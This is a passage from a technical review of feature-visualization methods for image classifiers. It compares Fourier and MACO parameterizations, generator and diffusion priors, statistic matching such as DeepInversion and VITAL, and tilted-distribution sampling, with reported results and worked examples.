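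The scaling is essential because without it, the Fourier transform only changes coordinates, and plain gradient ascent takes the same path as it would over pixels. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) credit the Fourier step with suppressing noise, but their printed algorithm has no scaling factors. If their code also omits them, the random shifts and rotations probably suppressed most of the noise.

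In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, and the Fourier transform doesn't remove this correlation. *Feature Visualization* measures the correlation in the training images and searches along three uncorrelated colour axes instead. The images looked a lot better and developed faster, although the article notes that a fair comparison is difficult because each version needs its own tuning.

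The technique is still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it, with a 1/f-type scaling, to the SAE features of a network that analyzes images of patients' neurons. Szokalski and Modrzejewski used a similar method in their work on Stable Diffusion, but divided the frequency components of the gradient by f instead of scaling the parameters.

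Building the image from coarse and fine layers has much the same effect. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) write the image as a sum of images of every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and change them all at once. The 1 × 1 image sets the colour of the whole frame, so its gradient combines the slopes of every pixel, and broad shapes form easily. They applied this to CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a piece of text. Changing the pixels directly gave noise, while the layered version gave recognizable volcanoes, city skylines and flags, with about the same balance of frequencies as natural photographs.

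These pictures are attractive, but some of the choices behind them make them less useful as explanations. CLIP gives a high score to an image that just spells out the requested words, so Fort and Whitaker added a penalty for resembling the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". The penalty makes sense for producing a nice picture of a volcano, but it hides one of the most interesting things CLIP responds to.

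*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) measures the benefit of starting the search at low resolution. TRIBE v2 is a model that predicts brain activity, and the target was its prediction for an area that responds to faces. A search at full resolution activated this target 3.6 times as strongly as the average of the other brain areas. A search that began at 64 × 64 pixels and moved up to 256 × 256 raised the ratio to 13.3. Working in greyscale also helped, because colour searches produced a visible face under a pink and teal high-frequency overlay. However, a greyscale search can't show whether the target responds to colour.

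### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

The Fourier method works less well on larger networks. When Fel and colleagues used it to generate images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, the images had, on average, far more high-frequency content than photographs do. Images generated from older networks such as VGG showed no such excess. Making the high frequencies change more slowly, as the method does, was apparently not enough for the vision transformer.

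Their solution, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), takes away the search's control over the strength of the waves. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

This works because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Combining the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another produces an image that looks like the second photograph. MACO also halves the number of values to search over and has no penalty weight λ to tune. At each step it adds a little noise and crops the image at random, to about a quarter of its area on average. It also keeps a running record of the gradients, which it uses to add transparency where the search barely changed the image.

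Fel and colleagues then tested the images on six other classifiers. For images generated from a standard vision transformer, these classifiers assigned the intended class to 48% to 84% of the MACO images, compared with 25% to 62% of the Fourier ones. For images from a convolutional ResNet, the figures were 82% to 97% for MACO and 20% to 64% for Fourier. The MACO images were still far from looking like real photographs, and FID, a standard measure of that distance, was only slightly lower for them than for the Fourier images, at 242 compared with 258 for the transformer and 313 compared with 318 for the ResNet.

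Fixing the magnitudes doesn't achieve this by itself, because phases alone can evidently produce fragile patterns too. When Fel and colleagues ran MACO on FlexiViT without the crops and added noise, its distance from real photographs rose from 208 to 325, slightly worse than the Fourier method's 313 without its transformations. The average logit rose from about 5 to nearly 12.

MACO's main limitation is that it can't show when a unit prefers unusual frequencies. For instance, a unit that detects a fine regular mesh would respond most to an image with nearly all its strength in a few high frequencies, and MACO can't generate such an image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, particularly one that exposes a feature the model shouldn't be using, may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images. It would then score worse on their measures.

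### Typical settings and running times

There is no agreed recipe, but these published settings are reasonable places to start:

| Source | Steps | Optimizer and initial step size | Changes made at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | 2,560 | Adam, 0.05 | Shifts of up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 more; scaling by up to 5%; rotation by up to 5° |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | 400 | Adam, 0.1 | Shifts of up to 32 pixels, colour changes, noise |
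| Fel and colleagues | 256 | NAdam, 1.0 | Crops to about 25% of the image, noise |
| Fort and Whitaker | 100 | Stochastic gradient descent, 0.2 | Shifts of up to 56 pixels, noise |

Adam and NAdam are versions of gradient ascent that adjust the step size separately for each number being optimized. The step sizes in the table are not comparable because one search changes phases, another changes pixels, and a third changes a stack of images. Ghiasi and colleagues also use a total variation penalty with a weight of 0.00005.

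Generating a single image takes little time. Ghiasi and colleagues needed at most 90 seconds on one RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) timed MACO at 23 to 28 seconds, and Fort and Whitaker's method takes seconds. Generating an image for every feature in a model takes much longer. The transformer that Ghiasi and colleagues studied most has 12 blocks with 3,072 features each in the part they inverted. At 90 seconds per feature, one card would need 38 days.

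### The range from noise to photographs

*Feature Visualization* orders these methods by how strongly they restrict the search. With no restriction, the result is an adversarial pattern. Penalties on high frequencies come next, then random transformations, then learned priors, in which a second model trained on real images keeps the results realistic. The most restrictive method is to search a dataset, which can only return real images. MACO sits near the frequency penalties, although it takes one statistic, the average magnitudes, from real photographs.

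Images near the dataset end of the spectrum include things that often appear with the target, such as the arm holding a dumbbell, while images farther from that end are unlike anything the model normally receives. It therefore helps to examine images for the same target at more than one point on the spectrum.

Ghiasi and colleagues did this by pairing each generated image with the photographs that activated the feature most. The image generated for one feature in the fifth layer looked like gravel. The photograph that activated this feature most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and someone who saw only that photograph would probably have guessed that the feature detected lizards. A map of the activations showed that the feature was active on the stones but not on the lizard.

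A map like this is especially useful in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that early SAE features often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so it is hard to tell from the whole photograph what they respond to. The paper shows the most activating patches instead.

### Signs that a search has gone wrong

Checkerboards and fine static are the easiest faults to spot. They usually mean that the search needs stronger frequency control or larger random shifts.

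Repeated fragments are harder to interpret. An image for "bell pepper" may contain pieces of shiny green skin scattered around the frame and no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network learned the overall shape of a pepper or only its local parts, and note that the search could be responsible. The search can easily raise the score by adding another patch of skin, but it is difficult to change separate pixels until they form one coherent vegetable. Random crops may make this worse, since an image scores well on every crop only if each part of it contains something that activates the target. If the target is a channel, the objective directly rewards repetition.

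Sometimes, though, a generated image repeats an object because the model responds more strongly to several copies of it. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, ran a standard collection of 50,000 test photographs through ResNet18 and looked at the "Siberian husky" logit. The photograph with the highest value belonged to the class "dogsled", and extremely high values occurred for photographs with several dogs. A generated image full of huskies would therefore accurately show what raises this logit. Comparing the logit on real photographs with one and with several copies of an object is a simple way to check whether the repetition reflects the model.

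Running the search from several random starts is also useful. Different starts often lead to similar images, as Erhan and his colleagues first noticed in 2009, so large differences can mean that the search is getting stuck in poor solutions or that the target responds to several unrelated things. Fort and Whitaker report that the quality of their images varies between runs and prompts, and that some CLIP models gave especially bad results for no obvious reason.

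Finally, the model may not assign a generated image to the class it was made for. The search aims only to raise that class's logit, and other logits can rise further. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of images made for the hartebeest class, an African antelope, which also strongly activate the unit for the similar-looking impala.

### Vision transformers and other current networks

Görgün and colleagues used this last check to compare methods on five networks. ResNet50 assigned 21% of its own Fourier images and 29% of its MACO images to the intended class. The figures were 60% and 66% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and 25% and 44% for ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. They also used CLIP to label the images, as a rough substitute for a person. Depending on the network, CLIP correctly labeled 2% to 10% of the Fourier images and 4% to 18% of the MACO images, compared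 with 65% to 71% of real photographs.

These results look much worse than those of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognized more than 80% of the MACO images from a ResNet. The two groups used different ResNets and image sizes, and Görgün and colleagues were testing MACO as a competitor to their own method, which matches the statistics of real photographs. The success of these methods depends heavily on settings, so neither set of figures shows how accurate MACO is in general. The groups do agree that MACO usually beats the Fourier method.

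Vision transformers have their own difficulties. Zhu and Cangelosi ran the same procedure on three convolutional networks and one transformer, ViT-B/16. The ladybug images from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, contained clusters of ladybugs. The images from the transformer had the right colours and spots but were more abstract and lacked clear boundaries.

The choice of target matters more here than the choice of regularizer. In each block of a transformer, attention layers move information between patches using lists of numbers called keys, queries and values. A feed-forward layer then processes each patch separately. When Ghiasi and colleagues inverted single keys, queries and values, they got high-frequency noise at every depth. With the same settings, units inside the feed-forward layer gave clear images, from edges and textures in the early layers to whole objects in the late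 ones. They confirmed that the approach works on 38 transformer models of several designs.

Their explanation is that concepts are crowded together in the keys, queries and values, which have only 768 numbers per patch. The feed-forward layer briefly expands to 3,072, which leaves more room to keep concepts apart. This is the superposition hypothesis again. If it is right, separating the concepts with a sparse autoencoder should help transformers in particular.

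Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, provide a test of this. For each of 1,000 photographs, they found the six units that contributed most to the classifier's decision and used MACO to generate one image that activated all six. They then checked whether the classifier put this image in the same class as the photograph:

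| Classifier | Raw units | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

DINO trains a network on unlabeled images. The image method was the same throughout, so MACO can produce images that a transformer classifies as intended, provided the target is suitable. The autoencoder made results worse on the convolutional networks, whose raw units already worked well.

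The 99% figure calls for some caution because this autoencoder, like Flovik's, takes its input from just before the classification layer, where a feature can nearly correspond to a class. Activating the six features that mattered most for "box turtle" may therefore produce the label "box turtle" almost automatically, whether or not a person could see a turtle in the image.

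## Keeping generated images realistic with real data and generative models

Smoothing penalties and random shifts remove static from an image, but they match only the local statistics of photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey. They can't turn scattered pieces of bell pepper into a whole one. That requires drawing on real images, which researchers have done by searching inside an image generator, matching the activations that photographs produce, or steering a text-to-image model. These methods produce much better pictures, but they risk reintroducing correlates, such as the arm holding a dumbbell.

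### Searching inside an image generator

An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, kept both the generator G and the classifier fixed and searched for the best code y:

y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The gradient runs from the target unit back to the pixels, then through the generator to its input code. The search can only return images the generator can produce, which rules out most noise.

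Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. They also trained it to produce reconstructions that another network could not tell from real photographs, which avoids the blur that comes from minimizing pixel errors alone.

The layer that supplies the codes matters a lot. Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, whereas codes from a fully connected layer, where every unit receives information from the whole image, produced complete objects such as a single table lamp. The 2016 paper suggests that this is because units that each cover a small area can't represent whether the picture contains one robin or four, so the search has to adjust each area without coordinating it with the others. It also helped to keep each number in the code within roughly the range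 that real photographs produce.

The generator was trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but it also worked well for a scene classifier. It worked less well for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose designs differ more from CaffeNet's. It generated poor images of faces for hidden units that respond to faces.

### Matching averages stored in the network

DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs neither a generator nor any photographs. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel during training and keep a running record of its mean and variance. This record is a rough summary of how the network responds to real images. DeepInversion generates a batch of images together, raises their class scores, and adds a penalty over these layers:

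R = Σ_l (‖m_l − μ_l‖ + ‖v_l − σ²_l‖)

Here m_l and v_l are the means and variances that the generated batch produces in layer l, and μ_l and σ²_l are the stored ones.

The stored averages describe the whole training set, and a single picture of a banana shouldn't have the same statistics, so the method needs a large batch. When Görgün and colleagues tested it on ResNet50, CLIP recognized 30% of the images made in batches of 64 and only 5% of those made one at a time. DeepInversion also doesn't work on standard vision transformers, because they have no batch normalization, and it generates images only for classes.

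A mean and a variance also leave out a lot of information. Activations of (0, 0, 3, 3) and (0.63, 0.63, 0.63, 4.10) both have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, but the first might come from a picture with two eyes and the second from a picture with one.

### VITAL: matching the full distribution

VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues developed, compares full distributions of activations and uses photographs chosen for the target. Unlike the other methods, it never maximizes the target's activation. It looks for an image that produces much the same activations as the photographs do:

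1. Choose reference images. For a class, VITAL takes 50 random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, it cuts training photographs into patches, ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit, and keeps the top 50 that come from different photographs.
2. Run the references through the network and record each channel's activations in several layers.
3. For each channel, sort the activations of every reference image and average the sorted lists.
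4. Start from noise, and change the pixels so that the image's own sorted activations move toward these averages. Random shifts and small penalties on noise and extreme pixel values help to suppress artifacts.

A made-up channel with four positions shows how the sorting works. Suppose two reference photographs give it activations of (3, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 5). Sorted, these become (0, 0, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 2, 5), and their average is (0, 0, 1.5, 4). The generated image currently produces (5, 3, 6, 4), perhaps because copies of one pattern fill the frame. Its two lowest values, 3 and 4, each get a target of 0, while 5 gets 1.5 and 6 gets 4. In the original order, the targets are (1.5, 0, 4, 0), and the loss is the average squared difference:

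[(5 − 1.5)² + (3 − 0)² + (6 − 4)² + (4 − 0)²] / 4 ≈ 10.3

Reducing this loss leaves the pattern strong in one position, weakens it in another and removes it from the other two. The photographs determine how often and how strongly the channel should respond, but the generated image keeps its own layout.

Photographs that activate the same unit often share a background as well as an object. If a unit detects ears, and most of the animals in its reference patches stand on grass, matching every channel would add grass to the generated image. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that works backward from the target unit, dividing its activation among the units that contributed to it. If a grass channel has an activation of 6 and a relevance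 of 0, its value in the matching is 0, while an ear channel with an activation of 4 and a relevance of 0.5 has a value of 2, so the matching no longer favors adding grass.

Görgün and colleagues left this step out of their main class images. When they applied it to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed mainly the cap. They describe a trade-off in which the whole mushroom is easier for a person to recognize, but the cap is closer to what the classifier uses.

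### How VITAL compares

Görgün and colleagues put DeepInversion and VITAL through the same CLIP test as MACO. The table shows how often CLIP named the right class:

| Network | Real photographs | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69% | 13% | 30% | 67% |
| DenseNet121 | 71% | 9% | 10% | 59% |
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 7% | – | 64% |
| ViT-L-16 | 65% | 4% | – | 68% |
| ViT-L-32 | 66% | 18% | – | 56% |

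The networks assigned between 90% and almost 100% of the images VITAL generated for them to the intended class. DeepInversion reached 100% on the two networks it could work with, as expected for a method that directly raises the class score.

These figures show that VITAL's images are clear, but they don't measure how much of each image comes from the network. VITAL is the only method in the table that receives photographs of the class. A method that returned one of those photographs would match the scores in the "real photographs" column without explaining anything about the network.

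The results for units inside ResNet50 are more informative. For 90 units, Görgün and colleagues compared the generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. VITAL's images activated the unit more strongly than these photographs in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 26% for MACO's, even though MACO maximizes the activation and VITAL doesn't.

Their main user study had 58 volunteers and three parts. Participants first rated, from 1 to 5, how well images matched the names of ten classes. They then rated how well images for ten inner units matched the crops that activated each unit most. Finally, they described nine unlabeled images in their own words, and a text encoder measured how close each description came to the class name. In this part, each participant saw only one method's image for each class.

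VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two parts. In the free descriptions, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than theirs, and 95% of its descriptions scored above about 0.5, compared with a threshold of about 0.25 for the other methods. The free descriptions are the best evidence because participants weren't told what to look for. The study's design favours VITAL in the ratings for inner units, since participants compared the images with the same kind of crops that VITAL uses as references.

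A second study asked 42 people to predict how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, would affect a unit. For nine inner units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. For four classes, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%, and MACO reached 93%. VITAL's advantage was therefore much smaller when the task was about the network's behaviour rather than how the picture looked, although the questions were too easy to allow a much larger advantage.

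VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, including processing the references, while DeepInversion takes one to three minutes. For units inside the network, VITAL takes two to three minutes. Its worst results are for complicated scenes, such as those with an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner. Its Persian cat from ResNet50 has an unrealistic structure, and its images of a scorpion and a water snake from ViT-L-32 don't clearly show either animal. Sorting probably contributes to these failures, because it preserves how strongly each channel responds but discards the locations of the responses.

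### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion contain far more information about real images than 50 photographs do. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) searched for the prompt whose pictures best activate a class or a unit. They used a "soft prompt", in which some of the words are lists of numbers that needn't match any real word. Each optimization step generates a picture from fresh noise, runs the classifier on it, and follows the gradient back through the diffusion model to the prompt. The noise is changed each time because a prompt optimized for one starting point tends to work only there. Generating a picture can normally take hundreds of denoising steps, so they used a faster version that takes fewer than ten.

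Fixed words in the prompt can narrow the search. For example, beginning the prompt with "A texture of" produces the textures that most support a class. However, the search is unstable, and some starting points lead to unclear images.

Because people can't read soft prompts, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. It gives BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, a sentence that begins "a picture of a" and has several words missing, and optimizes an extra input that influences which words BERT picks. The gradient is very weak after passing back through the classifier, the diffusion model and the choice of words, so *DEXTER* adds an objective that pulls BERT toward the words that have worked best so far. With this objective, the classifier recognized the target class in 75% of the resulting pictures, compared with 12% without it. A second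 language model then writes a report from captions of the pictures.

Carnemolla and colleagues also asked 100 online workers to compare images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the regions of photographs that activated particular units. The workers more often found a shared concept or context in DEXTER's images, and a shared colour, shape or texture in DiffExplainer's. Optimizing a DEXTER prompt takes about ten minutes per class on three high-end graphics cards.

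Prompts made of real words are a poor way to generate a pattern that has no name. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested DiffExplainer and DEXTER on an SAE feature in DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO. The feature appears to respond to wing-like shapes. DiffExplainer's soft prompt raised its activation to 16.5, while DEXTER's real words raised it only to 1.4.

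### Whether the classifier or the prior drew the arm

The main objection to all these methods is that a viewer can't tell which parts of a picture come from the model under study and which come from the prior. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues writes the search in a form that makes the problem easy to see. Apart from some random noise, each step changes the image by

ε₁ ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x

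where p(c|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, and p(x) is how likely the image is under the prior. An arm can enter through either term. If the classifier responds only to the metal weights, the first term never draws one, but a prior trained on gym photographs adds it through the second, because a dumbbell floating in mid-air is very unlikely in a gym photograph.

A rough calculation shows how a prior can hide whether a classifier relies on arms to recognize dumbbells. The calculation assumes that an image's chance of being generated is proportional to its frequency under the prior times the classifier's probability for "dumbbell", and that 95% of the prior's dumbbell pictures include an arm. If the classifier ignores arms, 95% of the generated images will include one. If it gives pictures without an arm half the probability it gives pictures with one, the share rises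 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 97%. A few dozen images would not be enough to tell these two classifiers apart. If only half of the prior's dumbbell pictures included an arm, the shares would be 50% and 67%.

Priors learned from real images contribute a great deal. Carnemolla and colleagues also gave Stable Diffusion prompts containing little more than the class name. For 15 classes whose most important units respond to the object itself, the classifier recognized 86% of these pictures, compared with 88% for DEXTER's optimized prompts, so the search added almost nothing. For 15 classes whose most important units respond to something else, such as the surroundings, it recognized 43% with the simple prompts and 63% with the optimized ones, so the classifier had more influence there.

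A high activation doesn't show that everything in a generated image reflects what the feature responds to. Zhou and colleagues steered a diffusion model toward an SAE feature while also pushing it, with increasing strength, toward a description of a great white shark. The content of the images changed dramatically, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A biased prior could change the content in the same way without any such description.

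### Separating the two

The most direct check is to change the prior. If the arm disappears when gym photographs are replaced with pictures of dumbbells on racks, the classifier's response did not depend on it. CaffeNet has already been used for a comparison of this kind. For the class "bee", the 2016 generator produced bees, whereas DiffExplainer produced flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the older generator concealed the classifier's biases by reproducing its own training data. But DiffExplainer's prior, Stable Diffusion, also has biases, so the disagreement alone shows only that the choice of prior matters.

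The flower pictures are informative because they contain no bee. If CaffeNet labels one of them "bee", then the label doesn't require a bee, whichever prior was used to generate the picture. An additional object in a picture is weaker evidence because it may not affect the label. Similarly, a bare arm that a classifier labels "dumbbell" would be more informative than an arm holding a dumbbell.

Zhou and colleagues changed the prior from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to one trained only on 70,000 faces. One measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another barely changed. They take this as a sign that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But the measures assess how good the images look, so it is unclear whether people would have described the features differently.

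Another possible control is to run the search on an untrained copy of the classifier, since anything recognizable in the result must then come from the prior. The 2016 study did something similar by inverting undertrained networks. The quality of the pictures followed the networks' accuracy to some extent, which suggests that the trained network does contribute to them. But this control would not show whether the prior adds an arm to a dumbbell, because an untrained classifier gives the search no reason to draw a dumbbell. A better baseline is a set of dumbbell pictures that the prior generates without the classifier, like the class-name prompts above. If almost all of them include an arm, an arm in the generated image is very weak evidence that the classifier responds to arms.

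The strongest evidence in favour of generators comes from networks with known peculiarities. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for one network, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring the images for the third. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, yet it produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes. A generator can therefore show properties that its own training data lacked, but this doesn't prove that it adds nothing of its own to the images. Researchers could test this with dumbbells by training one classifier on photographs with arms and another on photographs without them, then inverting both with the same generator.

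Matching statistics instead of using a generator doesn't remove the problem, because the statistics also come from photographs. If most of VITAL's reference photographs of dumbbells include an arm, the channels that respond to skin and elbows will be active in them. The search will reproduce that activity even if those channels don't affect the dumbbell logit. Görgün and colleagues tested the references' influence by contaminating a set of 50 with photographs from other classes. With 20 such photographs, the share of images that CLIP recognized fell from 67% to 47%. ResNet50 still assigned more than 99% of the images to the intended class, so its predictions didn't reveal the problem. Relevance weighting is a more direct remedy, because a channel that doesn't affect the logit should get a score near zero, but it depends on how well LRP identifies what the network uses.

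A researcher can also separately test a cue suggested by a picture. Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent cue from DEXTER's report on each of 30 classes, added it to a plain prompt with the class name, and generated new pictures. On average, the classifier recognized 81% of them, compared with 65% without the cue. Adding the cue raised the recognition rate for 20 classes, made no difference for seven, and lowered it for three. The largest drop was 17 percentage points, for "rifle", when the cue was "individuals in dark clothing". That cue presumably came from Stable Diffusion or the language model that wrote the report.

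## Getting a representative set instead of one extreme example

Most of the methods so far look for the input that activates a target most strongly. Even when a good prior makes that input look like a photograph, it may be quite different from the inputs that usually activate the target. For example, in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) studied a neuron in CaffeNet that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector. Images that gave it an activation between 170 and 200 showed mostly human faces. Images in the 260 to 300 range showed furry dog faces instead, so someone who saw only the strongest examples would probably have called it a dog detector.

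### Why the maximum is rarely typical

The most likely outcome can be very unusual, even in simple cases. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But that sequence has a probability of less than one in 10²². Tossing the coin 100 times will almost always give roughly 60 heads, because there are so many more sequences of that kind.

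Zhou and colleagues point out that maximizing a(x) − λR(x), the activation minus a penalty, is equivalent to finding the highest peak of a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). They illustrate the problem with a list of d independent numbers, each following a bell curve centred on zero. The peak is the list of all zeros, but random samples lie about √d away from it. With 100 numbers, the chance that a sample falls within half that distance is below one in a million, and it shrinks exponentially as d grows. A perfect search therefore returns something that random sampling from the same distribution would almost never produce. The same thing happens with images, which have far more than 100 numbers.

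The numbers in a real image aren't independent, so this is an illustration, not a proof about any particular network. But the searches in Stable Diffusion did produce something similar, with activations about three times their normal level. It's also hard to infer much about the rest of a unit's behaviour from its peak, since two units can share a peak and respond differently to everything else.

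### Asking for several different examples

The simplest remedy is to generate several images together and reward differences between them, the method that exposed the neuron for cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* illustrates the benefit using a unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. An ordinary search produced an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The images had fur in common, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. The dataset examples, including a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, broadly supported this reading.

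The reward for being different needs a measure of similarity. The article takes one from research on transferring artistic styles between pictures. For each image, it computes a table M with an entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

M_ij = Σ a_i a_j

The sum runs over all positions in the image, so the entry is large if the two channels tend to respond in the same places. The location of those places doesn't matter, so an image with a dog's head moved to another corner doesn't count as new. The search then subtracts from its objective the cosine similarity between the tables of each pair of images.

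Suppose a tiny image has one position and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. An image with both has activations of (1, 1), so all four entries of its table are 1. An image with only fur has activations of (1, 0), and its table is (1, 0, 0, 0). The similarity between these two images is 0.5, compared with 1 for identical images. If the search starts with two images that both contain fur and eyes, it can reduce the penalty by removing the eyes from one. This doesn't lower the fur unit's activation, so a viewer learns that the eyes were unnecessary.

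The search can also lower the penalty by adding details that have nothing to do with the unit. If both images show only fur, adding eyes to one of them reduces the similarity to 0.5. *Feature Visualization* reports this kind of artifact, including unrelated eyes. The penalty can also make images differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, we want separate pictures of a football, a golf ball and a tennis ball, but the search may return mixtures of them.

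Clustering real images gives more natural divisions. *Feature Visualization* describes how Wei and colleagues recorded a network's activations over the whole training set, clustered them, and generated an image for the centre of each cluster. Nguyen, Yosinski and collaborators instead started each search from the average of a cluster of similar training images. They hoped each search would stay near the kind of image it started from, such as a close-up of a dog or a dog in profile. This had limited success, and Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán describe the resulting images as noisy and not very diverse. Clusters also cover only what the training set contains, so they may be less useful for predicting how the model behaves on other data.

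Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's own method combines a diversity reward with a limit on the activation. It searches for a set of codes c₁, …, c_n for an image generator G that maximizes

Σ_(i,j) ‖E(G(c_i)) − E(G(c_j))‖², with z₁ ≤ f(G(c_i)) ≤ z₂ for every i

Here f is the neuron's activation, z₁ and z₂ are the ends of the chosen range, and E converts each image into activations from a late layer of CaffeNet, because distances between raw pixels are too sensitive to small changes. Optimizing hundreds of images at once would take too much memory, so the method first finds ten within the range, which takes about four minutes. It then moves them a step at a time and keeps every new image that stays within the range.

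For the volcano class, the new method produced images of lava flowing into water, with no volcano. Images with more lava and smoke activated the neuron more. On three classes, the images were further apart than those from an earlier sampling method, although the comparison used the same distance that the new method maximizes.

A diverse set still isn't necessarily representative. A method that pushes images as far apart as possible gives a rare case the same weight as the most common one. To show what usually activates a unit, the set has to reflect how often different inputs occur.

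### The closest distribution to natural images

Sampling does this by drawing inputs at random, so that common kinds of input appear often and rare kinds seldom. Let p(x) be the frequency of image x among natural images, and s(x) its score, meaning the activation it gives the target. We want a new distribution q whose images have an average score of at least m, but which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

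KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q puts more weight on images that are rare under p. Zhou and colleagues propose that the best explanation of a feature is the q that minimizes this divergence. If natural images don't already reach the required average, the answer is the tilted distribution

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and β ≥ 0 is set so that the average score is exactly m. The proof is short. The definition of q_β gives log [q_β(x) / p(x)] = β s(x) − log Z, so for any other candidate q,

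KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β × (average score under q) − log Z

Every candidate has an average score of at least m, so the second term can't be lower than βm. The last term is the same for all of them. The first term is never negative and reaches zero only when q is q_β, so no other distribution can do better.

A made-up feature that responds to tennis balls, and more weakly to the places where people play tennis, shows what tilting does. The shares are rounded, and the last column keeps only images with a score of at least 2:

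| Image | Natural share | Score | Natural share × exp(score) | Tilted share (β = 1) | Share with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Tennis court | 0.15 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Tennis ball | 0.05 | 4 | 2.73 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 5.15, and dividing each entry by Z gives the tilted shares. Tilting raises the average score from 0.8 to 2.7. At β = 0 the tilted shares equal the natural shares, and as β grows they approach 100% tennis balls, the result activation maximization gives.

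The cutoff resembles the common practice of collecting dataset examples above some threshold. Its average score is 2.5, slightly lower than the tilted distribution's, but it is further from natural images, with a KL divergence of 1.61 compared with 1.07. Three quarters of its images are tennis courts that only just pass the threshold, so a viewer would probably conclude that the feature detects tennis courts. The cutoff is also more sensitive to its setting. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.1 leaves only balls, while raising the tilted distribution's β from 1 to 1.1 only increases its share of balls from 0.53 to 0.60.

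Zhou and colleagues prove that a tilted distribution is always at least as close to natural images as a cutoff with the same average score. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the tilted distribution is constructed to be the closest one with that average. The proof doesn't show that people learn more from tilted samples. They might not, because in the example a tenth of the tilted images have nothing to do with the feature, while the cutoff shows only images that activate it.

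Zhou and colleagues also compared tilting with the cutoff in a simulation with two-dimensional points in four clusters, where the score depended on a point's direction from the centre. They adjusted both methods to give the same average score, on a scale from 0 to 8. At an average of 5, tilting moved 15% of the probability away from its natural place, and the cutoff moved 20%. At an average of 7, the figures were 51% and 62%. Slightly raising the required average also changed the cutoff's distribution more than tilting's. At the highest level, the changes were 3.5% for the cutoff and 1.9% for tilting. The simulation confirms the theory, but the differences are moderate.

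### EnergyDPS: sampling with a diffusion model

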